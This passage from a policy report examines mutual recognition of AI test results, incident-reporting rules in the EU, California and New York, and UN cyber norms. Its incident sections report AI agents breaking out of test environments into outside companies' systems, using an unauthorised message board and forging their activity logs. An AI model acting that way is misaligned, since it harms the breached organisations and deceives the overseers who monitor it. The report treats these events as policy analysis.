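Neither reason is a strong argument against sharing this material with another government in confidence. A partner institute can keep questions out of training data just as well as the original evaluator can, and most governments can safely store a dangerous document. Evaluators could therefore write a public report without the sensitive items and a fuller version for partners who agree to protect it. The fuller version would let another institute rerun part of the test or check the grading.

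This would work best for unclassified work by CAISI and UK AISI, as long as they got the developer's permission before testing began. A company is more likely to agree then than after a bad result. It would do little for the NSA's cyber results, because the agency classifies its whole benchmarking process and would have to decide separately which allies could read even the method.

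## How does mutual recognition work for other products?

Governments already accept each other's test results for many products, from firewalls to passenger aircraft. The arrangements differ in detail, but most of them combine the same five parts:

1. A common specification. Governments agree on what testers must check and how.
2. Accredited laboratories. An independent body confirms that a laboratory is competent and impartial before it may test anything.
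3. Peer review. Experts from other countries inspect each national scheme, meaning the office that supervises the laboratories and issues the certificates.
4. A defined scope. Governments promise to accept certificates only for certain products, or only up to a certain depth of testing.
5. A right to refuse. A government can still reject a foreign certificate in exceptional cases, usually for national security.

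The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement has all five. It is also the closest precedent for AI testing because it covers the security of IT products. It has operated since the late 1990s, so its faults are now visible.

### From a Swedish firewall to an Australian buyer

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating security. Suppose a Swedish company wants to sell a firewall to the Australian government. It first writes a Security Target, a document that identifies the exact product and lists the security claims to test. For many kinds of product, it can take those claims from a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a type of product such as firewalls. The company then hires a licensed laboratory, whose staff set up the firewall by following the company's manual, run the prescribed tests, look up known vulnerabilities and try some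 attacks. Swedish officials review this work and issue a certificate, which Australia accepts without repeating the tests.

Australian officials don't see most of the evidence. Patel (2026), a former laboratory evaluator, explains in *SoK* that the Security Target and a certification report are public but the laboratory's detailed technical report is not. Australia therefore relies mainly on trust in the Swedish process.

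This is the fifth rung on the ladder of alignment, accepting a foreign verdict. The verdict means only that one version of the firewall, set up in one particular way, met the claims in its Security Target. Australia still decides whether that is good enough for its tax office.

Under its own terms, the arrangement has no binding effect in national or international law, and a member can leave by giving notice. Article 3 lets a member refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the law, in particular when the product will protect classified or similarly sensitive information. An Australian ministry could accept the Swedish firewall for its ordinary offices and still demand more tests before using it on a secret network.

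### Who issues certificates, and who checks the issuers

The Common Criteria Portal, the arrangement's official website, lists 36 members. Eighteen may issue certificates and the other eighteen only accept them, so a country can join without having any laboratories. Seven of the ten members of the AI testing Network may issue certificates: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain only accepts them. Kenya and the EU as a bloc are not members of the arrangement, although many EU countries are.

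A country that wants to issue certificates must let experts from other members observe its staff during real evaluations and judge their work. Existing issuers undergo a similar review about every five years. Between reviews, each national scheme oversees its own laboratories. In the United States, each laboratory must complete a commercial evaluation every year under government supervision, and the scheme records points against the laboratory for any problems the scheme finds, according to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP*. The NSA, which classifies its AI benchmark, runs the American scheme and so has long experience of accepting foreign test results for other technology.

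Issuing certificates takes money and staff, and some countries have given it up. The Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* records that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped in 2019. The centre had concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security and that British buyers and developers had little demand for certificates. Britain still accepts foreign certificates and helps to write Protection Profiles. Singapore left the arrangement in 2015 because it lacked the resources to run its programme properly. It returned a year later as a member that only accepted certificates, and became an issuer in 2019.

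### Why members agreed to recognise less

Evaluators can examine a product at seven depths, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). EAL1 mostly checks that the product works as described, while EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of its design. Members accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4 until 2014, when 26 governments revised the arrangement. After a three-year transition, the general limit fell to EAL2.

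Recognition can still reach EAL4 if the product meets a collaborative Protection Profile, written jointly by governments, manufacturers and laboratories. Without such a profile, a certificate at EAL3 or above counts as EAL2. In May 2024, for example, France certified a family of Samsung smartcard chips at EAL6+ (Common Criteria Portal, *Certified Products*, 2024). Under the arrangement, South Korea, where Samsung is based, only has to recognise that certificate as EAL2.

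Officially, the aim was to raise the security of ordinary products without making them dearer or later to market. Shared profiles would make results comparable and reproducible, and would spare companies from certifying a product several times against slightly different national requirements. The testing company atsec offered a blunter explanation. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), one of its evaluators wrote that some nations had apparently decided they could not trust others' certificates at the levels they had been accepting. The writer disliked the new direction and worked for a company that sells evaluations, so this is partisan testimony. But members certainly do test in different ways, as the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* makes clear with its figures for July 2025:

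| Issuing country | Current certificates | At EAL3 or above | At EAL5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 407 | 387 | 282 |
| Netherlands | 300 | 274 | 142 |
| Germany | 252 | 215 | 76 |
| United States | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 146 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 139 | 6 | 0 |
| Twelve others | 364 | 117 | 19 |
| Total | 1,794 | 999 | 519 |

France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 500 of the 519 certificates at EAL5 or above. The United States issued none, because it no longer uses assurance levels and instead evaluates every product in a category against the same Protection Profile. More than half of all current certificates are at levels that other members do not have to recognise in full unless a collaborative profile applies.

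The revision makes sense given how the testing works. A laboratory can follow written instructions to check whether a firewall rejects an expired security certificate, and another laboratory should get the same answer. But as Patel points out, nobody can write instructions for finding an unknown flaw. The result depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The members kept full recognition for the work they could standardise and reduced it for the work that relied more on judgement.

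### Fewer countries, deeper trust

European governments went further among themselves. Their first agreement, between eleven countries including Norway and Switzerland, took effect in March 1998, according to *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Under the 2010 version, known as SOG-IS, members accepted certificates up to EAL4 for products in general, and higher-level certificates in a few technical domains, chiefly smartcards. Only schemes that had passed a stricter review could issue those higher-level certificates. Germany could therefore accept the Samsung certificate at its full assurance level.

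Smartcards suited mutual recognition. They and related chips make up 708 of the 1,794 current certificates, so the laboratories get a lot of practice on similar products. Laboratories, manufacturers and agencies also maintain a shared list of attacks and score each one by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it requires. A German evaluator therefore knows what a French evaluator means by reporting that a chip resists strong attackers.

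The EU has since replaced this arrangement between governments with a legal one. Certificates issued under its own scheme, the EUCC, are valid in every member state. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that the old national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026.

France and Germany also have a separate agreement for a quicker kind of test, the *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement* between BSI and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Evaluators spend a fixed amount of working time, typically about five weeks for one person in France, trying to break the product. This requires much less paperwork than a Common Criteria evaluation, and each agency knows how much effort went into the other's results.

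### Slow certificates and their gaps

A Common Criteria project typically takes a year including preparation, according to *How long does evaluation take?*, a page by the standard's users' forum (CCUF). Because product lifecycles are short, Canada now wants the evaluation itself finished within six months of the product's listing, though it allows extensions (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions*, 2025). In a survey for *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), 60.66 per cent of participants agreed that evaluation took too long relative to a product's life. One participant, from a telecommunications equipment company, said that cloud software with monthly releases could not fit the timetable.

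Certificates stay on the official list for five years, but the evaluated version may be out of date within weeks. When the manufacturer issues a security patch, Patel explains, customers can either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with its known flaw. A certificate can be extended to an updated product, but the procedures are slower than attackers.

Some certified products have failed badly. Researchers found a flaw called ROCA in chips certified at high levels. Other researchers defeated a certified terminal for entering bank card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. Patel also reports a long-standing criticism that manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a commercial reason not to test too thoroughly. When a flawed product is certified, every country that recognises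 the certificate accepts the product too, usually without seeing the technical report that might have revealed the flaw.

### When Europe stopped taking Boeing's approval on trust

Aviation regulators have relied on each other when much more was at stake. Under a US–EU agreement in force since 2011, the regulator in the manufacturer's home territory certifies a new aircraft design. The other regulator then validates it by checking selected points instead of repeating the whole investigation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it later that month.

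Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. A panel of American and foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so European regulators who relied on the FAA were also relying on the manufacturer.

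EASA grounded the MAX a day before the FAA did and refused to let the FAA approve Boeing's repairs on its behalf. It reviewed the flight controls itself, ran its own test flights, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Its conditions also differed slightly from the FAA's. For example, it allowed pilots to cut the power to a falsely triggered stall warning and temporarily barred certain high-precision landings.

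The agreement survived, but EASA announced that it would look more closely at later Boeing projects, including the 777X. We can't know whether a fuller European review in 2017 would have found the fault. EASA could take work back at short notice only because it still employed engineers who could do it. A government would lose that option if it closed its own testing team because a partner's was better.

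### Labels for cameras and smart speakers

Mutual recognition can also start with two countries and one type of product. Singapore and Finland run schemes that put security labels on internet-connected consumer devices, and in October 2021 they agreed to accept each other's labels. Singapore reached similar agreements with Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. It helped that the schemes drew on the same European standard, ETSI EN 303 645, which bans universal default passwords, among other things.

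The schemes didn't have to be identical. Singapore's scheme has four levels and treats a Finnish label as equivalent to level three and a German label to level two. Manufacturers still have to earn level four, which requires penetration testing by a laboratory, in Singapore.

An agreement between two countries doesn't automatically extend to a third. Singapore accepts both Finnish and South Korean labels, but that doesn't oblige Finland to accept South Korean ones. In October 2025, Singapore and several partners launched a wider labelling initiative to bring more schemes together. Progress has probably been easier because the stakes are low. If a government wrongly accepts a label on a smart lamp, it can easily correct the mistake.

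### What carries over to frontier AI

Peer review would transfer most easily. Canadian evaluators could sit with UK AISI while it tested an open-weight model, read the transcripts and check the grading, without seeing an unreleased model or a classified question. The Network's first joint exercise did some of this checking, and three institutes found that their software scored the same answers differently. But the Common Criteria can draw reviewers from eighteen issuers, while very few institutes have tested frontier models before release. Those few would mostly review each other, and would have reason to avoid criticizing each other.

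The division between issuing and accepting members would also suit AI. Most governments will never have the staff or computing power to test a frontier model properly, but they could still help write the specification and use the results.

Accreditation is harder to transfer to AI testing. General laboratory rules on keeping records and avoiding conflicts of interest still apply, but competence is more difficult to judge while experts disagree about what a good evaluation looks like. There is also no separate office that checks the testing UK AISI and CAISI do, whereas in the Common Criteria a government office checks the testing done by private laboratories.

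The Common Criteria have no single pass mark, so the lack of an agreed one for frontier AI is less of an obstacle than it seems. Each certificate is a finding about the claims in one Security Target, and an AI evaluation could be tied to a stated claim in the same way. However, companies could pick easy claims. Patel describes certificates that quietly leave out the features customers depend on most. Shared profiles prevent this but take time to develop. The members of the Common Criteria arrangement adopted the idea in September 2012 and published the first collaborative profiles in February 2015, for well-understood products such as disk encryption and network devices.

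Certifying a frozen version does not carry over to frontier AI. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold during a one-year certification project (2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9), and a five-year certificate would be meaningless. *Chain of trust* (2024) notes that when a product is built from several certified components, German and Dutch authorities require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate every 18 months. Even 18 months would span several generations of frontier models.

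The EU's December 2025 rules for the EUCC, published on EUR-Lex, distinguish major from minor changes to a certified product, so that a small update need not have the same consequences as a redesign. Engineers can usually tell which functions a firewall patch affects, but a little extra training can alter an AI model's behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. Testers may therefore have to rerun much of the evaluation to find out whether a change was minor. Short tests with a fixed amount of effort, like the French and German ones, are a better starting point for AI models than the full Common Criteria process.

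The biggest mismatch with frontier AI is in the kind of testing governments need. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement readily accept each other's routine checks, but in 2014 they cut back their recognition of more demanding evaluations. Governments need demanding evaluations of frontier models because they want to know what a skilled and persistent attacker could get out of them. Europe's smartcard agreement shows that countries can recognise such work, but it involved a small group of governments and one kind of product, and its laboratories had spent years comparing attacks. AI evaluators have had much less time to work together, and they often have good reason to keep their best attacks secret.

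Companies' incentives differ as well. Manufacturers spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a Common Criteria certificate because some government customers won't buy without one. A voluntary test by UK AISI gives a developer useful advice but not access to a market. The EU's testing requirements are closer to Common Criteria in this respect, since a developer has to meet them to sell there.

Governments could easily copy the right to refuse, but it would be hard to limit. Most firewalls are never used on classified networks, so a national security exception leaves most of that market unaffected. Governments test frontier models mainly for national security reasons, so a broad exception could excuse them from accepting any result at all. EASA responded more narrowly to the 737 MAX, keeping its agreement with the United States but doing its own work on the systems it no longer trusted the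 FAA to check.

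## Can incident reporting and other disclosure be made compatible?

Disclosure looks easier to align than testing, because a government can act on a foreign warning without trusting the foreign government's tests. If an AI agent breaks into a company in Ohio, officials in London can alert British companies even if the two countries disagree on how to evaluate the model. But developers disclose several kinds of information, and no single form or deadline would suit every kind.

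In a published safety report, a developer explains how it looks for dangers and what it found in a particular model. Customers, researchers and foreign governments can read it. The report normally comes out with the model, so the developer has time to check it and remove trade secrets.

A company files an incident report to tell an authority that something has gone wrong. Officials need the report within days if they are to warn anyone else, often before the company knows the cause. They have good reason to keep it confidential at first, because the victim's systems may still be open to attack and early accounts are often wrong.

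A vulnerability report gives the technical details of a software flaw to the people who can fix it. They need the report immediately, and almost nobody else should have it until a patch is ready. Security researchers commonly give a manufacturer about 90 days before publishing the details.

One event can call for all three kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that by 8 July the company had told JFrog, which makes a program the models had exploited, about one flaw. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. Publishing the flaw on 8 July could have helped attackers. Saying nothing until the technical report was ready would have left other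 developers uninformed for five more weeks, and the July announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests.

### What developers must report

Published reports are already nearly aligned within the United States. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so one set of documents can serve both states. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also send the European AI Office a detailed report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

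The rules on incidents differ more:

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | European AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What counts | Deaths and other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury or death from model theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same as California |
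| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, up to 15 for other harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Clock starts | When the developer learns its model was involved | On discovery | On confirmation, or once the facts support a reasonable belief |
| Afterwards | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amendment | Optional amendment |
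| In force | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The European definition is the broadest. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters among the incidents that signatories must report. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act, but the Act's own definition doesn't explicitly mention cyber breaches.

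The American definition is very narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

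In California and New York, the reporting duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California encourages but does not require reports about smaller models, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

American reports can also be very short. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four items for the reporting form as California does: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could supply all four without naming the model or the victim.

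### What remains voluntary

No federal law requires American developers to report AI incidents as such. The federal government relies on cooperation, and since June 2026 it has had a new channel for one kind of disclosure, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the NSA, CISA and other officials.

AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to join. Participants are supposed to coordinate searches, confirm that each suspected flaw is real, decide which repairs come first, and distribute patches. The order matters because software maintainers can't fix thousands of flaws at once.

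The clearinghouse deals with vulnerabilities and is a poor substitute for incident reporting. The order has no deadline for reporting a flaw and no provision for disclosing how it was found. Officials could have received reports of every flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited without learning that agents had exploited them.

Britain has no reporting duty specific to frontier AI either. UK AISI chose to publish its account of the unauthorised actions models took during its own tests in July. British law requires organisations to report many leaks of personal data to the data protection regulator within 72 hours. But that duty falls mainly on whoever holds the data, and the report need not explain what an AI model did.

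### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI had warnings well before July. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

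OpenAI beat every deadline in the table, counting from 20 July. But a report would have been more useful after the June alert, because outsiders might have asked why the test was still running. At that point OpenAI knew only about misbehaviour on its own network, which hadn't yet harmed Hugging Face, so probably none of the three regimes required a report.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The two organisations it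 managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic also acted quickly once it knew, but by then about three months had passed since the first break-in. Every deadline in the table starts from some form of discovery, so a company that doesn't read its logs is unlikely to have to report anything. Requiring companies to monitor their tests would help with this, but shortening the deadlines would not.

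California's emergency office concluded that it was not entitled to a report on OpenAI. One of its officials told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding strengthens the argument that the agents deceived their developer, though the condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet. The state attorney general opened an investigation anyway. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

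### The Commission asks for more

In September, the European Commission was looking into a May incident in which OpenAI agents had allegedly taken over a German website. A spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The reported remarks don't include the date the Commission received it. The public learned of the incident from the press about four months after it happened.

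In October the Commission announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg's sources said that by early December officials were preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

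The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act extends that far. The answer affects reporting as well as fines. If the exemption covers these tests, Europe's broad definition of an incident may not apply to a break-in by an unreleased model, and developers usually test their most capable models before releasing them.

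### One break-in, followed through each regime

Suppose that in 2027 an American developer that has signed the Code is testing an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 March an agent leaves the test environment and copies customer records from a Dutch web-hosting company. On 3 March the developer's staff see an alert about odd network traffic, and on 10 March they confirm what happened. The break-in has injured nobody and caused €2 million of damage.

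| Authority | If the agent hid nothing | If it forged its logs |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 15 March, unless the research exemption applies | Same |
| New York | No report | 13 March, if the catastrophic-risk condition is also met |
| California | No report | 25 March, on the same condition |
| US federal government | No report | No report |
| UK AISI | No report | No report |
| Dutch data protection authority | The hosting company reports within 72 hours of learning of the breach | Same |

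If the agent forged its logs, the developer may owe three reports on the same event. This duplication is mild, because the developer could write one account by 13 March and send it to all three offices, adding the extra details that the Brussels office wants.

The date of the alert could cause more trouble, because two authorities could read the same logs and disagree about whether the developer was late. If New York decides that the alert on 3 March supported a reasonable belief, the developer's deadline was 6 March, four days before its staff had confirmed anything. European officials might likewise argue that the developer knew enough on 3 March, which would move their deadline to 8 March.

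A real conflict would arise only if one government forbade what another required. For instance, American officials might classify details of a flaw that the agent had used, and the AI Office might then ask for those details in a follow-up report. The developer couldn't satisfy both, but it could still tell the AI Office that the break-in had happened, when, and who was affected.

The more likely failure is that the developer tells no one about the breach. If the agent hid nothing and the research exemption applies, the developer doesn't have to report it to any AI authority. Neither state's frontier AI reporting rules require the developer to tell the hosting company, which can't report a breach it doesn't know about. Other laws or a contract might require disclosure.

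### Common forms, and who fills them in

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, already runs two international formats. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly cause it. That distinction would help with cases like the June alert, which American law does not cover because nobody had yet been harmed.

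There is little sign that frontier developers use this framework to report to governments. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws don't mention it. The Commission has shown more interest. In 2025, it drafted guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, and named alignment with the OECD's work as an aim. The guidance did not cover frontier models as such.

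The OECD's public incident monitor is busier, but it relies on news coverage and AI-generated summaries. It describes the break-ins by Anthropic's models in two entries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so anyone counting entries could count the same events twice. The monitor also can't include an incident that a company has reported only in confidence. It is a good source for public cases, but it can't replace reports from the companies involved.

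The G7's Hiroshima process has attracted more developers. It began in 2023 as a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and since 2025 companies have been able to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow it. About twenty organisations published answers in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The answers describe general practices, such as how a company identifies risks and handles incidents. The questionnaire could therefore become a common format for published safety reports, but companies can't use it to alert a government to a specific recent incident, such as an AI agent breaking into someone's network.

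### Facts travel better than verdicts

An authority that receives an incident report needs to know what happened, when, and who else might be in danger, but it doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. A foreign government can use that information without access to the model, its own testing team or an agreed threshold, and it can often check the report with the victim.

California and New York have written a form of recognition into their laws. Officials in each state may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule. New York also requires a copy of each federal report. The same approach could work between countries, but both laws limit it to federal rules, and Congress hasn't passed a suitable one.

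Passing reports between governments would take some legal work. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that doesn't exclude foreign ones. California's list of recipients contains only American bodies.

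Company leaders say they want broader reporting. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for rapid systems to report and classify incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, suggested mandatory sharing of agents' full activity records. These proposals differ widely in scope. Amodei's wording could exclude a break-in at one mid-sized company, while Delangue's proposal would give outsiders enough detail to work out what the agents had done.

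### The fear of liability

The main objection is that a company won't volunteer facts that others can use against it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it faced an investigation in California and the prospect of another in Brussels, with fines of up to 3 per cent of annual turnover. In section 4 of the same order that created the voluntary clearinghouse, the White House told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by using AI agents to take data. Prosecutors would normally have to prove intent, which is hard when an agent acted against its developer's wishes, but a company lawyer might still advise saying as little as possible.

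OpenAI disclosed a great deal, but its openness had limits. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood agreed to examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which a court would ask in deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent. These limits fit the objection well, though there may have been other reasons for them, such as security or lack of time.

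Compulsory reporting solves only part of the problem. A company can still submit three vague sentences, which may be enough to satisfy the state laws. The penalty for not reporting may also be small. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report, which is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million.

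Confidentiality helps, and both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. But confidentiality doesn't protect a company from the government itself. New York's office must consider passing each report to the state attorney general, who brings lawsuits under the act. American aviation offers stronger protection. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though not for accidents or crimes.

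Legislators could offer similar protection for early, complete reports of AI near misses, such as an agent that reached the internet but harmed nobody. This protection would be harder to justify after a break-in, when another company has suffered a loss and may need the report to prove what happened.

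## Did states keep earlier cyber norms?

Governments' promises to share AI test results, or not to obstruct a partner's testers, are usually not legally binding. Since 2015, governments have made similar non-binding promises about hacking, which diplomats call norms, meaning shared expectations of conduct. Enough time has passed to check whether governments kept them.

States have been surprisingly good at agreeing on cyber norms. UN members have endorsed the same 11 norms by consensus, and the agreement has survived a breakdown in talks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. There is much less evidence that the norms have changed how states behave. Agreement is easy to confirm because it is written down, but showing that a norm changed a state's conduct requires knowing what the state did in secret, whether the norm covered it, and what the state would have done anyway.

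### Eleven norms and a breakdown

In June 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in a report for the UN General Assembly, the *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Three are prohibitions. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, should not damage critical infrastructure, and should not attack another country's computer emergency teams. The other eight are mostly about cooperating, taking precautions or weighing evidence carefully. For example, a government should help another country that asks for assistance when its infrastructure is under attack, and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

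The experts wrote that the norms were not meant to rule out anything that international law already allows. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

The next group, of 25 experts, failed to agree in June 2017. The American expert explained why in a statement, Markoff (2017), *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*. Markoff had wanted the report to state clearly how the laws on self-defence, armed conflict and countermeasures apply to cyber operations. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Russia, China and Cuba opposed this wording, according to *Back to Square One?* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. The Cipher Brief's *Geopolitics Eclipses International Law* explains that the objectors feared a mention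 of self-defence would legitimise military responses to cyberattacks. Markoff suspected them of wanting no limits on their own operations.

Observers still disagree about how close the group came to agreement. CFR's *The Year in Review* describes one account in which the experts had settled about 95 per cent of the text before Cuba refused to compromise at the last moment. In the other account, the two sides' positions were irreconcilable from the start.

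Markoff acknowledged that the experts had made progress on how to put the norms into practice, but the group needed consensus on the whole report, so it lost that work too when members disagreed on other issues. Officials negotiating AI testing could make the same mistake if they put an agreement on reporting formats, which most governments would accept, in the same document as disputed rules on who may delay a release.

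### Two tracks, then one

In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two competing groups. Russia's proposal for a working group open to every UN member passed by 119 votes to 46, and the United States' proposal for a group of 25 experts passed by 138 to 12. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both.

Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 11 norms, avoiding the risk that each would write its own rules. The experts added guidance on each norm and settled part of the 2017 dispute by noting that the law of armed conflict applies only during armed conflict. Late in 2021, the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports.

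A second open working group ran from 2021 to 2025 and agreed to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, summarises the body's first substantive meeting, held in July 2026. Delegates adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027, and the chair confirmed who would lead two specialist groups. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on the skills and institutions countries need to protect themselves.

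Much of the disagreement was procedural. Nicaragua, Venezuela and others argued that all members should have approved the group leaders. Some states had objected to accrediting outside organisations, including Chatham House, a British think tank. Delegates spoke at length about how AI helps attackers find flaws and lowers the skill they need, but some wanted the Mechanism to avoid duplicating other UN talks on governing AI. By mid-November the chair was sending out guiding questions for the specialist groups.

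The Mechanism is therefore running, but it has no power to investigate or punish a breach. States also haven't settled what the underlying law means. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace. That is 19 per cent of the UN's members.

### The infrastructure norm against the record

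The most important of the 11 norms concerns critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its use in serving the public.

The first serious test came quickly. On 23 December 2015, the same day the General Assembly endorsed the report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Governments have since attributed several other operations to states:

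| Operation | Effect | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Power cuts lasting hours | US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020 |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England | The US, Britain and others blamed North Korea that December |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide; about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate | Britain, the US and others blamed Russia's military in February 2018 |
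| Viasat, February 2022 | Cut satellite internet in Ukraine; disrupted remote control of thousands of German wind turbines | The EU, Britain, the US and others blamed Russia in May 2022 |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed 2023 | Hidden access to American energy, water and transport networks | The US and its Five Eyes partners blamed China |

The accused governments deny responsibility. If the attributions are right, at least two countries whose experts agreed to the norm, Russia and China, have since attacked infrastructure or prepared to. Russia's record is especially hard to reconcile with its diplomacy, because the Viasat attack came less than three months after the General Assembly adopted the resolution that Russia had sponsored with the United States.

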